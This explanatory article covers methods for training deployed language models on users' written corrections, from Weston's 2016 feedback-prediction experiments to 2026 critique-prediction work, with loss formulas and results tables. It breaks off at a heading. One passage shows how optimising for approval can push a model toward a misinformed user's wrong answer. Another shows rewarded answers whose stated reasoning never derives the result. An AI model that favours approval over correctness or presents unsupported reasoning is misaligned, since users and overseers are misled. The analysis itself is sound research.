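# Learning from users' written feedback: turning corrections into updates of a deployed model

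## What a user's reply can teach a model

A language model is a program that continues text. It computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one) and writes an answer by drawing one token after another. The numbers it uses to compute those probabilities, often many billions of them, are its weights. Developers set the weights during training and usually don't change them after deployment.

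When a deployed model's answer is wrong or misses the point, users type a correction, a complaint or a request for another try. Researchers call these comments language feedback, and this article covers methods that use them to make lasting changes to the model's weights. The comments are attractive as training data because users write them anyway and they often identify the fault. They are difficult to use because most training methods need either a grade or an example of a good answer, and a complaint is neither.

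### Where a correction can be kept

Within a conversation, a user's corrections usually work. The model processes the whole exchange again before each answer, so an objection in one message shapes the next answer without changing the weights. This is called in-context learning. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2026) points out that the adaptation ends with the conversation. A new chat, even with the same user, starts from the original model.

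Updating the weights after every correction would solve that, but Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026), in *Learning on the Job*, point out that it requires training infrastructure, risks wiping out old abilities (catastrophic forgetting), and calls for a fresh round of evaluation and safety checks each time. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) treats the loss of certification as the main obstacle. A released model accumulates benchmark reports, integration tests, outside sign-offs and reviews by red teams, who try to make it misbehave. All of these apply to one exact set of weights, so strictly speaking, nobody has tested the model once its weights change.

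A system can also keep a correction by storing it as a note outside the model, which takes less compute than training on it. When a new request comes in, the system searches its notes and adds the relevant ones to the conversation, where the model uses them through in-context learning. Ai, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *MemoryBench*, write such a system's answer as f(θ, M, q), where θ is the weights, M is the stored text and q is the request. Saving a note changes M instead of θ, which training would change.

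The benefit of notes seems to depend on what goes into them. Tablan and colleagues gave an agent (a model that acts through software tools) 97 customer-service tasks in a simulated bank, with four attempts at each. Notes based only on right-or-wrong verdicts raised the agent's success rate to 1.6 times its rate without notes, while notes based on corrections raised it to 2.6 times. But each correction was a complete, verified solution, far more than a frustrated user would type, and the agent was then tested on the same tasks. All three researchers work for the company that makes the memory system. Ai and colleagues used simulated users and tested on cases separate from those that had received feedback. They found that current memory systems use feedback poorly.

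The one fairly direct comparison of notes with weight changes comes from Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026). In *OpenClaw-RL*, they simulated three users with simple stylistic wishes and counted the sessions a small model needed before its first reply satisfied them three times in a row. When the users shared one model, training the weights took 10.3 sessions on average, against 14.5 and 14.9 for two memory systems. When each user had a separate model, the advantage nearly disappeared, at 15.0 sessions against 15.1. Notes do, however, take up room in later conversations, which weight changes don't.

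An operator can change θ without changing every weight by training an adapter, a small set of numbers that sits beside the frozen original weights. In *LoRA* (2021), the trainer freezes a large weight matrix W, learns two thin matrices B and A, and adds their product, so that the model computes with W + BA. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it has 16.8 million entries, while B and A with a width of 8 have about 65,500 in total. For GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, the method can cut the number of trainable weights by a factor of 10,000. The operator can also remove the adapter to restore the old model, but while it is in place, the old test reports no longer describe the model that people are using.

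### One exchange and some vocabulary

*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter et al., 2026) gives an example simple enough to use in explaining every method. A user asks the model to answer YES or NO to the question "Is water wet?" The model answers, "YES, water is wet." The user objects, "I said YES or NO only."

They split conversations like this into interaction triples (x, y, o), where x is the conversation so far, including the question and its instruction, y is the model's answer, and o is the user's next message. A longer chat yields one triple for each answer that got a reply, and x gets longer with each triple.

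The model gives every possible answer y a probability given x, written π(y | x). A model viewed this way is called a policy. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given x and the tokens before it. In the example, it is the probability of YES, times the probability of a comma after YES, times the probability of "water" after that, and so on to the end.

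Training starts from a loss, a number that the trainer wants to make small. The gradient describes how a slight change in each weight would change the loss, and a gradient update moves all the trainable weights a small step in the direction that reduces it. The methods below differ mainly in the loss, and so in what the model learns from the same three messages.

### Imitating the log

The simplest course is to treat the conversation as more text to imitate. Developers train models this way in the first place, on huge collections of writing. For one triple, the next-token loss is

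L(log) = − Σᵢ log π(yᵢ | x, y₁…yᵢ₋₁) − Σⱼ log π(oⱼ | x, y, o₁…oⱼ₋₁)

Here yᵢ is the i-th token of the answer, oⱼ is the j-th token of the user's reply, and Σ means a sum over all of these tokens. The logarithm of a probability is close to zero when the probability is close to one, and strongly negative when the probability is tiny. So to make the loss small, training must make both the answer and the complaint more probable.

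Nothing in the formula marks the answer as bad. The model should have stopped after YES, but the update raises the probability of the comma instead. Because the probabilities of all possible next tokens sum to one, stopping becomes less likely. With the second sum, a model could learn to predict the complaint perfectly and still give the answer that provokes it.

Kleine Buening and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on the first sum alone, by having it imitate the logged answers in WildFeedback, a set of real chats that contain signs of user feedback. Its score on IFEval, a test of following instructions, fell from 81.9 to 73.2. Its score on the knowledge test MMLU-Pro fell from 58.1 to 51.2, and its win rate on AlpacaEval, where another model judges the answers, fell from 37.9 to 18.9. Users had voiced some dissatisfaction in more than half of these conversations. This fits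 the explanation above, but the experiment is not a clean test of it because some of the logged answers came from older and weaker models such as GPT-3.5 Turbo. Copying those answers could have lowered Qwen's scores even if no user had complained.

### Ratings

A thumbs-down supplies the missing mark. The classic route from human judgements to weights, reinforcement learning from human feedback, runs through a reward model: a second model that learns from people's judgements to give any answer a score r(x, y). The trainer then looks for the policy that maximises

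E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

E stands for the average over prompts and over the policy's own answers, and π₀ is a frozen copy of the model from before this stage. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Here it is the average of log [π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)] over answers drawn from π, which is zero when the two policies agree. The number β sets how strongly moving away from π₀ is penalized. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) explain in *Direct Preference Optimization* that the penalty keeps the policy among answers that the reward model can score accurately, and stops it from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers.

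Reward models usually learn from pairs: a person sees two answers and picks the better one. Rafailov and colleagues showed that the trainer can skip the separate reward model and put the pairs straight into a loss for the policy. Their method, DPO, uses

L(pair) = − log σ( β log [π(y⁺ | x) / π₀(y⁺ | x)] − β log [π(y⁻ | x) / π₀(y⁻ | x)] )

where y⁺ is the preferred answer, y⁻ is the rejected one, and σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss shrinks as y⁺ gains probability relative to y⁻, with π₀ as the baseline for both. The updates are largest for pairs that the model currently ranks the wrong way round.

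The user saw only one answer, and nobody has supplied a better one. Ideally, the model would learn from a pair, such as a plain "YES" and the wordier "YES, water is wet." The terms for the shared token YES would then cancel, and the whole update would fall on the choice between stopping and continuing.

Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, built a loss for this situation, in which each answer carries only a single good-or-bad label. For a bad answer it is

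L(rating) = λ · [1 − σ( β ( z₀ − log [π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)] ) )]

The factor λ sets how heavily bad examples count, and z₀ is a reference point, an estimate of how far the policy as a whole has moved from π₀. For a good answer, z₀ and the logarithm swap places. In tests on models of 1 to 30 billion weights, Ethayarajh and colleagues matched or beat DPO with these weaker labels. They made their good and bad labels mostly by splitting existing preference pairs, so the result is stronger evidence for the loss function than for the value of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings collected in a live product.

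The formula uses only the probability of the whole answer, so a single number scales the update to every token. A thumbs-down therefore lowers the probability of the comma, "water is wet", and YES. Some of the lost probability may go to NO, although the user never disputed the YES. Over thousands of ratings such errors can average out, because short answers to questions like this one will collect fewer thumbs-down than long ones. It is impossible to tell from one rating which part of the answer the user disliked.

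### Using the reply itself

A user who replies "I said YES or NO only" tells the model which constraint it broke, which a thumbs-down does not. Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, place text feedback between the single bit of a rating and a full demonstration of the right answer. A critic can locate an error, name a broken constraint or suggest a fix. The rating losses above cannot take such a sentence as input, because it is neither a score nor a y⁺.

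So the trainer has to convert it. One option is a second model that reads the reply and issues a score, which throws away most of what the user wrote. Another is to have a model write the corrected answer, here a bare "YES", and then train on that. Kleine Buening and colleagues use the model's own ability to take a correction in context. They run the same model again with the user's message added to the prompt, which gives the hindsight policy π(y | x, o), and train the original policy towards it:

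L(reply) = Σᵢ KL( π(· | x, y₁…yᵢ₋₁) ‖ π̄(· | x, o, y₁…yᵢ₋₁) )

The dot stands for every possible next token. The bar over the second π means the trainer holds the hindsight policy fixed during each update, so only the model without the complaint changes.

Suppose that after YES, the model continues with a comma with probability 0.6 and stops with probability 0.3. With the user's objection in its context, the same model gives the comma 0.03 and stopping 0.95. The log-ratio is log(0.03 / 0.6), about −3, for the comma and log(0.95 / 0.3), about +1.2, for stopping, so the update makes the comma less likely and stopping more likely. The first token changes little, because the objection gives no reason to switch from YES to NO and the model's probabilities there are roughly the same with or without it. All of this assumes that the model understands the objection. If it doesn't, the signal can be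 weak, as Li and colleagues note.

How much a model can learn from a user's objection also depends on which model wrote the answer. Answers are on-policy data if they come from the model in training, and off-policy if they come from another model or an older version. Kleine Buening and colleagues used logged answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 to train other models. If the model in training would never have added "water is wet", correcting those words teaches it little.

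Statisticians correct for this by weighting each example by the ratio of the two models' probabilities for it. But the public logs do not record the old model's probabilities. The ratios also multiply along the answer, so a 10 per cent difference at each token becomes a factor of nearly 14,000 over a hundred tokens. Kleine Buening and colleagues leave the correction out and accept some bias. Song and colleagues had similar ratios when they trained a model on its own revised answers, and dropping them made training steadier and improved the final results.

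### How the signals compare

| | Logged text alone | Rating | Reply in words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information per message | Every token, but no verdict | One bit about the whole answer | Often the fault, sometimes the remedy |
| How often users give it | In every conversation | Rarely | More often than ratings, still in a minority of turns |
| Main ambiguity | Good and bad answers look alike | Which part was bad, and why | Whether it is feedback at all, and how far it applies |
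| What developers must build | Nothing beyond the log | A button, plus a reward model or a loss for single ratings | A way to detect feedback and a way to convert it |

Users express approval or annoyance in words more often than they click a rating button. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) examined nine weeks of logs from a coding assistant used inside Google. Developers clicked a thumb on 0.6 per cent of turns, whereas an automatic classifier found approval or annoyance in the wording of about 8 per cent, most of it annoyance. In 40,000 sessions with a Chinese assistant, *UXBench* (Hong, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) counted 65 clicks on the dislike button, 199 complaints in words and 10,337 cases in which the user just repeated the request. Such silent behaviour is the most plentiful signal but the hardest to interpret, because a repeated request may mean that the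 answer failed or that the user would like another one.

Neither ratings nor replies come from a representative sample of users. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of conversations with Anthropic's model Claude, warns that people who click thumbs up or down are self-selected and may do so mainly when an answer is notably good or bad. Written feedback tends to be negative. In the chats used in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025), only 1.25 per cent of user messages gave positive feedback, since satisfied people often just leave.

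Some replies give a verdict without saying what to change. Wang and colleagues distinguish "thanks, looks good", which provides only a score, from "you should have checked the file first", which also provides a direction. Their system scores every turn it can and extracts a hint only where it finds one. In the shared-model experiment described earlier, the model needed 10.3 sessions with both scores and hints, 14.1 with scores alone and 29.7 with hints alone. Although hints carry more information, learning from them alone was much slower, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the scarcity of hints and to the unstable updates that follow when a hint pulls the hindsight policy too far from the original.

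Even a clear reply may not show how broadly it applies. "I said YES or NO only" might apply to this question, every question with such an instruction, or everything this user will ever ask. A reply also reflects what the user believed, which may be wrong. Nam and colleagues note that programmers may be frustrated by a correct answer they do not understand or happy with one that is subtly wrong. If the user had replied that water is not wet, a thumbs-down and a hindsight update could both have pushed the model towards NO, whether or not that answer was correct.

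## Question-answering models trained to predict their teacher's reply (2016)

A model can also learn from a reply by trying to predict it. *Dialog-based Language Learning* (Weston, 2016) trained small question-answering networks to predict a teacher's reply to a student's answer. The networks learned to answer the questions, even without labels showing which replies were praise. Weston called this technique forward prediction; it is called feedback prediction here. Engineers had already used it to control robot arms and vehicles, but Weston knew of no earlier use in dialogue.

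### Ten kinds of teaching

Weston used two sets of questions. The bAbI set consists of very short stories in which, say, John moves to the bathroom and Mary to the kitchen, followed by questions about where they are. It had 1,000 training questions and 1,000 test questions for each kind of teaching. MovieQA had about 96,000 training questions on films, which the network answered using a database of about 85,000 facts.

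Scripts turned both datasets into dialogues in which a teacher asks a question, a student answers, and the teacher comments on the answer. In most versions, the student also receives a reward for a right answer, a signal separate from the text that Weston compares to a nod of the head.

| Kind of teaching | After a wrong answer, the teacher | Reward for right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Expert student | never comments, as the student is always right | None needed |
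| Right or wrong | only calls it wrong | Always |
| Answer supplied | gives the right answer | Always |
| Hint | gives the category of the right answer, such as "downstairs" | Always |
| Supporting fact | cites the fact that shows the right answer | Always |
| Partial reward | gives the right answer | Half the time |
| No reward | gives the right answer | Never |
| Mixture | only calls it wrong; other lessons show the expert | Always, outside the expert's lessons |
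| Asking for a correction | calls it wrong, then gives the answer when asked for help | Always |
| Asking for a fact | calls it wrong, then cites a fact when asked for help | Always |

Apart from the expert, the student was a script that gave the right answer 50, 10 or 1 per cent of the time and otherwise picked a wrong one at random. As a NIPS 2016 reviewer pointed out, the network never talked to the teacher during training, but learned from the teacher's exchanges with these other students.

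### Four ways to learn from the lessons

Weston used the same memory network design throughout. It turns the question into a list of numbers, compares this list with each sentence of the story, and blends in the sentences that match best. After comparing and blending twice, it gives each candidate answer a probability.

Plain imitation trains the network to give whatever answer the student gave. Reward-based imitation does the same but discards every answer that earned no reward. Feedback prediction trains the network to pick the teacher's actual reply from a list of candidates, without using the rewards. The fourth strategy combines reward-based imitation with feedback prediction in networks that share their weights.

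The tables give the percentage of test questions answered correctly. The three numbers in each cell are for students who were right 50, 10 and 1 per cent of the time.

| bAbI stories | Reward-based imitation | Feedback prediction | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert student | 100 / 100 / 100 | 23 / 30 / 29 | 99 / 99 / 100 |
| Right or wrong | 99 / 92 / 91 | 93 / 54 / 30 | 99 / 92 / 96 |
| Answer supplied | 99 / 96 / 92 | 99 / 96 / 99 | 99 / 100 / 98 |
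| Hint | 99 / 91 / 90 | 97 / 99 / 66 | 99 / 100 / 100 |
| Supporting fact | 100 / 96 / 83 | 98 / 99 / 100 | 100 / 99 / 100 |
| Partial reward | 98 / 81 / 59 | 100 / 100 / 99 | 99 / 100 / 99 |
| No reward | 20 / 22 / 29 | 100 / 98 / 99 | 98 / 99 / 99 |
| Mixture | 99 / 98 / 98 | 28 / 64 / 67 | 99 / 98 / 97 |
| Asking for a correction | 99 / 89 / 83 | 23 / 15 / 21 | 95 / 90 / 84 |
| Asking for a fact | 99 / 96 / 84 | 23 / 30 / 48 | 97 / 95 / 91 |

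| MovieQA | Reward-based imitation | Feedback prediction | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert student | 80 / 80 / 80 | 24 / 23 / 24 | 77 / 77 / 77 |
| Right or wrong | 52 / 32 / 26 | 48 / 34 / 24 | 68 / 53 / 34 |
| Answer supplied | 52 / 32 / 27 | 60 / 57 / 58 | 69 / 65 / 62 |
| Hint | 51 / 32 / 28 | 58 / 58 / 42 | 70 / 54 / 32 |
| Supporting fact | 51 / 32 / 26 | 43 / 44 / 33 | 66 / 53 / 40 |
| Partial reward | 49 / 32 / 24 | 60 / 58 / 58 | 70 / 63 / 62 |
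| No reward | 22 / 21 / 21 | 60 / 53 / 58 | 61 / 56 / 50 |
| Mixture | 63 / 53 / 51 | 46 / 31 / 23 | 72 / 69 / 69 |
| Asking for a correction | 52 / 34 / 26 | 67 / 52 / 44 | 68 / 52 / 39 |
| Asking for a fact | 52 / 34 / 27 | 51 / 44 / 35 | 69 / 53 / 36 |

Weston was surprised that feedback prediction could learn without rewards. In the no-reward rows, it solves the bAbI stories and gets more than half of the film questions right, while reward-based imitation has no examples to learn from and does no better than guessing. But the teacher in those lessons states the right answer after every mistake. The task is harder in the row where the teacher only says right or wrong, because feedback prediction ignores the reward and can learn only from variants of "yes" and "no". On the stories, it reached 93 per cent when the student was right half the time, but only 30 per cent, about the level of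 guessing, when the student was right 1 per cent of the time and a thousand lessons contained only about ten instances of "yes".

The comparison also somewhat favours feedback prediction, because reward-based imitation ignores replies such as "No, the answer is Timothy Dalton". Another NIPS reviewer wanted a stronger baseline that learned from the name in such a reply. Small differences in the bAbI table mean little, because networks that could only guess scored between 20 and 30 per cent.

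Models trained by plain imitation, which the tables leave out, scored 79 to 90 per cent on the stories when they copied a student who was right half the time. This was possible because the student's mistakes were spread randomly over many wrong answers, so the right answer was still the most common one.

### Why predicting the reply taught the network to answer

Weston's explanation was that nobody can predict whether the teacher will say "right" or "wrong" without knowing the right answer. Hugo Larochelle, a machine-learning researcher who summarized the paper at the time, had yet to understand why the method worked and could form no intuition for its central equation. In slightly different notation, the equation is

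h = Σₐ p(a | x) · ( eₐ + m · [a = y] )

The sum runs over all candidate answers a. Given the story and the question, x, the network assigns each candidate a probability p(a | x). The list of numbers eₐ represents the candidate, and [a = y] is 1 for the answer the student gave and 0 for all others. The network also learns m, a list of numbers that marks the student's answer. It uses h and x to predict the teacher's reply.

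When the equation is multiplied out, the student's answer appears only in the term p(y | x) · m. The network therefore has to weigh the candidates before it receives the student's answer, and the mark m is then scaled by the weight on that answer.

Suppose John is in the bathroom and there are six possible rooms. An untrained network gives each room a weight of about 1/6, so the mark is equally strong after right and wrong answers, and the network can only predict the usual mix of replies. Better predictions require different weights. With 0.9 on the bathroom and 0.02 on each of the other rooms, the mark is strong after a right answer and almost absent after a wrong one, which is enough to predict "yes" or "no". Weston then removed the layers that predict the reply and used the weights p(a | x) to answer new questions.

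A reply that supplies the answer teaches the network more directly. To choose between "No, the answer is kitchen" and "No, the answer is bathroom", the network needs the right room in h, which it can achieve by putting most of the weight on that room.

Nothing in this training marks "yes" as better than "no". The network could also predict the replies by spreading its weight over the five wrong rooms, which would give the mark a strength of 0 after a right answer and 0.2 after a wrong one. That gap is much smaller than the one between 0.9 and 0.02 when most of the weight is on the right room, and the difference probably helped push the network toward right answers. In *Interaction-Grounded Learning*, Xie, Langford and colleagues (2021) proved something similar for a learner that gets replies but no rewards and compares its own results with those of random answers. With six options, random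 guessing is right 1/6 of the time, so a learner that is always right differs from it by 5/6 and one that is always wrong by only 1/6. With two options both differences are 1/2, so this learner cannot tell which reply means it was right.

Feedback prediction also worked better when the student's mistakes were random. Weston repeated the right-or-wrong lessons with a student that was still right half the time but answered "bathroom" in half of the remaining cases, and the accuracy of feedback prediction fell from 93 to 68 per cent. A deployed model's errors are likely to be more like this student's, since a model tends to repeat its mistakes.

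### What an ordinary language model lacks

A language model trained on chat logs has no step that corresponds to Weston's equation. It reads from left to right, so it has the whole answer in its input when it starts predicting the user's reply. It can then compare the answer with the question without changing the probabilities it uses to write answers. Song and colleagues add feedback prediction to reinforcement learning in current models, and they treat the answer as a constant in the feedback-prediction loss. They call the benefit "not obvious a priori" because the model learns to predict criticism rather than to write a corrected answer.

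Training on the reply can still help the model answer questions indirectly, because it uses the same weights for both tasks. The training also changes how the model processes the question, which it reads before it writes anything. In *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) tested whether models compute things at one point in a text that are useful only later. They found clear evidence of this in an artificial task. In ordinary language modelling, the results suggested instead that the features most useful for the current token also serve later ones, although computing ahead increased with model size.

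Predicting replies may improve a language model's answers, but the design doesn't guarantee this. In *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a model only to predict rather coarse critiques, and its average score on mathematics tests fell from 27.0 to 9.1 per cent. Feedback prediction has worked better when added to reinforcement learning.

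### Learning from its own mistakes

Weston's experiments required a student whose accuracy could be set to exactly 10 per cent, so the experimenter had to know all the answers. *Dialogue Learning with Human-in-the-Loop* (2016), by Li, Miller and colleagues, including Weston, did not use such a student. Its network started with random weights, answered the questions itself, learned from the replies and then answered again.

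In one experiment, the network answered the whole bAbI training set, trained on the replies until it stopped improving, and then collected a new set of replies. The teacher supplied the right answer after each mistake and rewarded half of the right answers. This is the percentage of test questions that the network got right after each round:

| Method | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
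| Reward-based imitation | 74 | 87 | 90 | 96 | 96 | 98 |
| Feedback prediction | 99 | 96 | 100 | 30 | 100 | 29 |
| Feedback prediction, replies balanced | 99 | 97 | 97 | 97 | 97 | 97 |
| Feedback prediction, 25% random answers | 96 | 88 | 94 | 26 | 64 | 99 |
| Feedback prediction, 50% random answers | 98 | 98 | 99 | 98 | 95 | 99 |
| Both methods | 99 | 96 | 97 | 95 | 94 | 97 |

Feedback prediction worked until the network made hardly any mistakes. After the third round, nearly all of the new replies were some form of "yes", which a network can predict almost perfectly by always predicting "yes". The network no longer needed to put its weight on the right candidate, and its answers got worse. The bad answers drew more varied replies, and training on these helped the network recover, but it then collapsed again.

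Li and colleagues prevented the collapse by sorting the replies into groups and training equally on each group. Having the network answer at random half the time also worked, but a company could hardly give its customers random answers that often. Combining feedback prediction with reward-based imitation also kept the training stable.

They also tried replies from people, using workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, who wrote questions about films. The network first trained on 1,000 of these questions with their correct answers and reached 33.3 per cent accuracy on new questions. The workers then commented in their own words on 10,000 of its answers. Training on these with feedback prediction alone raised accuracy to 35.8 per cent, and reward-based imitation alone raised it to 37.5 per cent if every right answer earned a reward. The two methods combined reached 43.1 per cent without rewards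 on the 10,000 answers, and at most 44.3 per cent with them.

Ordinary training on 5,000 questions with correct answers gave 42.9 per cent. By that measure, 10,000 comments were as useful as about 4,000 correct answers. The content of the comments also mattered. When scripted replies that said only right or wrong replaced the human ones, the combined method reached 38.2 per cent without rewards, compared with 47.3 per cent when the scripts supplied the answer.

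### Two gaps between predicting replies and being right

A language model can predict feedback accurately and still answer badly. In an invented example, a model answers a question with A, which is wrong, 90 per cent of the time and with B, which is right, 10 per cent of the time. It has also learned to predict the user's reply, and assigns "that's right" a probability of 0.02 after A and 0.95 after B. Conversely, *Predicting vs. Acting* (2024) found that tuning models on human feedback, which trains them to act, makes them worse at predicting ordinary text, even after further training meant to restore that skill.

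One way to close the gap is to multiply the probability of each answer by the probability that the user will approve of it, and then rescale the results so that they sum to one:

π′(y | x) = π(y | x) · p(approval | x, y) / Σ_y′ π(y′ | x) · p(approval | x, y′)

This is Bayes' rule, which gives the probability that the model's answer was y, given that the user approved. In the example, the product is 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.018 for A and 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.095 for B, so the probability that the answer was B is 0.095 / 0.113, or about 84 per cent.

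The step is closely connected to reinforcement learning from human feedback. Luo and colleagues show that π′ is exactly the policy that maximises reward minus the KL penalty when the reward is log p(approval | x, y) and β is 1. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) had argued more generally for reading that objective as an update of the original model on evidence. A smaller β makes the update stronger. At β = 0.5 the approval probabilities are squared, and B rises to 99.6 per cent.

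The formula is hard to use because users judge complete answers, while a model writes one token at a time. An operator could generate many answers and select among them by predicted approval, but this takes a lot of computation if only one answer in ten is right. Luo and colleagues instead trained a model to write each answer after reading the question and the feedback that the answer had received. All of the feedback came from another model. To get a good answer, they put praise in the prompt. On one set of mathematics problems, the model got 68.5 per cent right when the prompt contained praise and 17.1 per cent when it contained harsh criticism, so it had learned to connect the feedback with how it answered.

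Approval can also differ from correctness. A misinformed user might say "that's right" with probability 0.9 after the wrong answer A and 0.2 after the right answer B. The model predicts this user's replies just as well as the first user's.

| Answer | Probability now | Approval, informed user | After reweighting | Approval, misinformed user | After reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (wrong) | 90% | 0.02 | 16% | 0.90 | 98% |
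| B (right) | 10% | 0.95 | 84% | 0.20 | 2% |

Reweighting now raises A to about 98 per cent. The approval rate rises from 83 to 88 per cent, while the share of right answers falls from 10 per cent to about 2. An operator who tracked only approval would count this as progress. Better predictions of the user's reply would not help, since the predictions were already accurate.

Neither gap affected the 2016 experiments. Weston's network used the same weights to choose an answer and to help predict the teacher's reply. The scripted teachers were always right, and the Mechanical Turk workers could see the correct answers when they wrote their comments. If the teacher had consistently and wrongly believed that Mary was in the bedroom, the same training would have taught the network to answer "bedroom".

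## Language models trained to predict critiques of their own answers (2025–2026)

Song and colleagues applied feedback prediction to a modern language model, the 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1. During training, a critic comments on the model's answer and the model tries again. The final test counts only the first attempt, because there is no critic when the model is in use and people want a good answer immediately.

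The critic was a much larger model, Qwen3-235B. It received the problem and the attempt, and wrote up to 200 words of hints ending with a verdict of correct or incorrect. In one published example, the model has to find a path through a small grid and answers that none exists. The critic replies that one of the moves is open, then lists every cell on the way to the goal. On the second attempt, the model gives the right path.

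### Why two-attempt training barely helped the first attempt

The main comparison was with GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning. The model writes eight answers to each prompt, and the trainer subtracts their average reward from each answer's reward. Training then makes answers with above-average rewards more probable and those with below-average rewards less probable.

A straightforward way to include critiques is to run GRPO on the attempts before and after the critique and maximise the sum of their rewards. On Knights and Knaves, a puzzle about who is lying, this gave 63.6 per cent correct on the second attempt and 35.2 per cent on the first. The first-attempt score was slightly below the 37.3 per cent reached by ordinary GRPO, which uses one attempt and no critiques.

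When a revised answer succeeds, the update makes it more probable given the question, the failed attempt and the critique. This teaches the model to use critiques, but the update does not target answering from the question alone, which is all the prompt contains in deployment. The first attempt also receives credit for the second attempt's reward, so training does less to discourage a wrong answer that leads to a good revision.

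On the path puzzles, the model trained with ordinary GRPO ended up answering "infeasible" for every grid, so its score of 38.5 per cent is probably the share of grids without a path. With two-attempt training, the second attempt reached 83.6 per cent, but the first stayed at 38.4. The one large exception was Binary Matrix, where the model works out each cell's distance to the nearest zero. There, two-attempt training raised the first attempt to 95.0 per cent, compared with 12.5 for ordinary GRPO. Song and colleagues do not explain this exception.

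### Training on the revised answer

One remedy is self-distillation: take the answer the model wrote with the critique in front of it, and make that answer more probable without the critique. The update is

(1/N) Σᵢ (r′ᵢ − b) · ∇ log π(y′ᵢ | x)

Here x is the question alone, y′ᵢ is the i-th revised answer, r′ᵢ is its reward, N is the group size and ∇ is the gradient. The prompt for the second attempt includes an instruction to write a new solution that mentions neither the critique nor the earlier attempt, so the revised answer can serve as a first answer.

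The choice of the baseline, b, matters. GRPO would use the average reward of the revised answers, and the model would then learn less from critiques as they became more effective. Suppose that revised answers are right 95 per cent of the time. The probability that all eight in a group are right is then 0.95⁸, or about 66 per cent. When that happens, every reward is 1 and equals the average, so the group produces no update.

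Song and colleagues instead use the average reward of the first attempts as the baseline, b. If two of the eight first attempts were right, b is 0.25, so each correct revision gets a weight of 0.75 and each wrong one gets −0.25. The update disappears only when the model no longer needs the critique. This baseline did better than the usual one in tests on Knights and Knaves and mathematics. Imitating only the correct revisions, a simpler and older method, did worse than either baseline because the model then learns nothing from the failed revisions.

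The reward checks only the final answer, so a response with poor reasoning can still be rewarded. In a published Knights and Knaves example, the critic points out a circular argument, and the revised answer assigns all five roles correctly, but its fourteen steps never derive them. The steps mention a truth table and a process of elimination, but the model works through neither before stating the result. Self-distillation would train the model to write such steps too.

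### Predicting the critique

The other remedy leaves the revised answers alone and trains the model to write the critic's comment. The trainer maximises

J(two attempts) − λ · L(feedback), where L(feedback) = − Σⱼ log π(oⱼ | x, y, o₁…oⱼ₋₁)

J is the expected sum of the two rewards, o is the critique, and λ was 0.2. The loss is the second sum in the next-token loss for chat logs, with a critic's words in place of a user's. The model is prompted for a critique with a special prompt, which separates this task from answering.

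In the table, scores before the slash are for the first attempt, and scores after it are for the second attempt, made with the critic's help. Puzzle and mathematics scores are percentages, and writing scores run from 1 to 10. DAPO and DeepMath are the two sets of training problems.

| Task | Untrained | GRPO, one attempt | GRPO, two attempts | Self-distillation | Feedback prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
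| Knights and Knaves | 5.8 / 11.9 | 37.3 | 35.2 / 63.6 | 80.2 / 89.6 | 88.0 / 91.0 |
| Binary Matrix | 0.1 / 0.1 | 12.5 | 95.0 / 97.8 | 97.6 / 98.9 | 97.8 / 99.3 |
| Shortest Path | 3.4 / 3.4 | 38.5 | 38.4 / 83.6 | 83.0 / 89.2 | 90.5 / 97.6 |
| MATH500 (DAPO) | 37.6 / 58.3 | 52.6 | 52.3 / 69.2 | 54.8 / 72.5 | 56.7 / 77.1 |
| MATH500 (DeepMath) | 37.6 / 58.3 | 55.8 | 57.8 / 74.1 | 59.8 / 76.5 | 63.6 / 79.3 |
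| AIME 2024 (DAPO) | 2.5 / 4.2 | 5.8 | 2.5 / 14.2 | 8.8 / 18.5 | 8.3 / 25.0 |
| AIME 2024 (DeepMath) | 2.5 / 4.2 | 4.2 | 5.0 / 13.3 | 5.8 / 20.3 | 5.8 / 20.8 |
| LitBench (stories) | 4.20 / 5.84 | 6.83 | 6.41 / 8.02 | 8.80 / 9.20 | 8.40 / 8.60 |
| WritingBench | 5.71 / – | 5.92 | 6.29 / – | 6.71 / – | 6.39 / – |

Both remedies beat both forms of GRPO on the first attempt in every row. The gains were very large on two of the puzzles, where the test problems closely resembled the training problems, and modest in mathematics. AIME has only 30 questions, so the gains there amounted to about one question or less. Feedback prediction did better than self-distillation on puzzles and most of the mathematics, but worse on writing. Song and colleagues also tried Feedback Descent, which uses comments to improve the prompt and leaves the weights unchanged. It barely improved the puzzle scores but scored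 8.25 on LitBench, well above GRPO.

Self-distillation did clearly worse on both tasks tested when the critic could only report that the previous answer was correct or incorrect. But the full critiques contain more information than most users' complaints. In the grid example the critic reveals the whole path, and in a mathematics example it supplies the correct sum. Some of the gain may therefore come from copying the critic, a model about thirty times larger, through its comments.

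A model trained to predict critiques can also critique its own answers. Song and colleagues had trained models answer problems from Knights and Knaves and MATH500, then criticise and revise their answers for up to five rounds. In mathematics, rewarding the model for self-critiques that led to good revisions produced about the same improvement over the rounds as training without that reward. Adding the feedback-prediction loss made the improvement markedly larger, though it still levelled off after a few rounds.

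### Why predicting a critique might help

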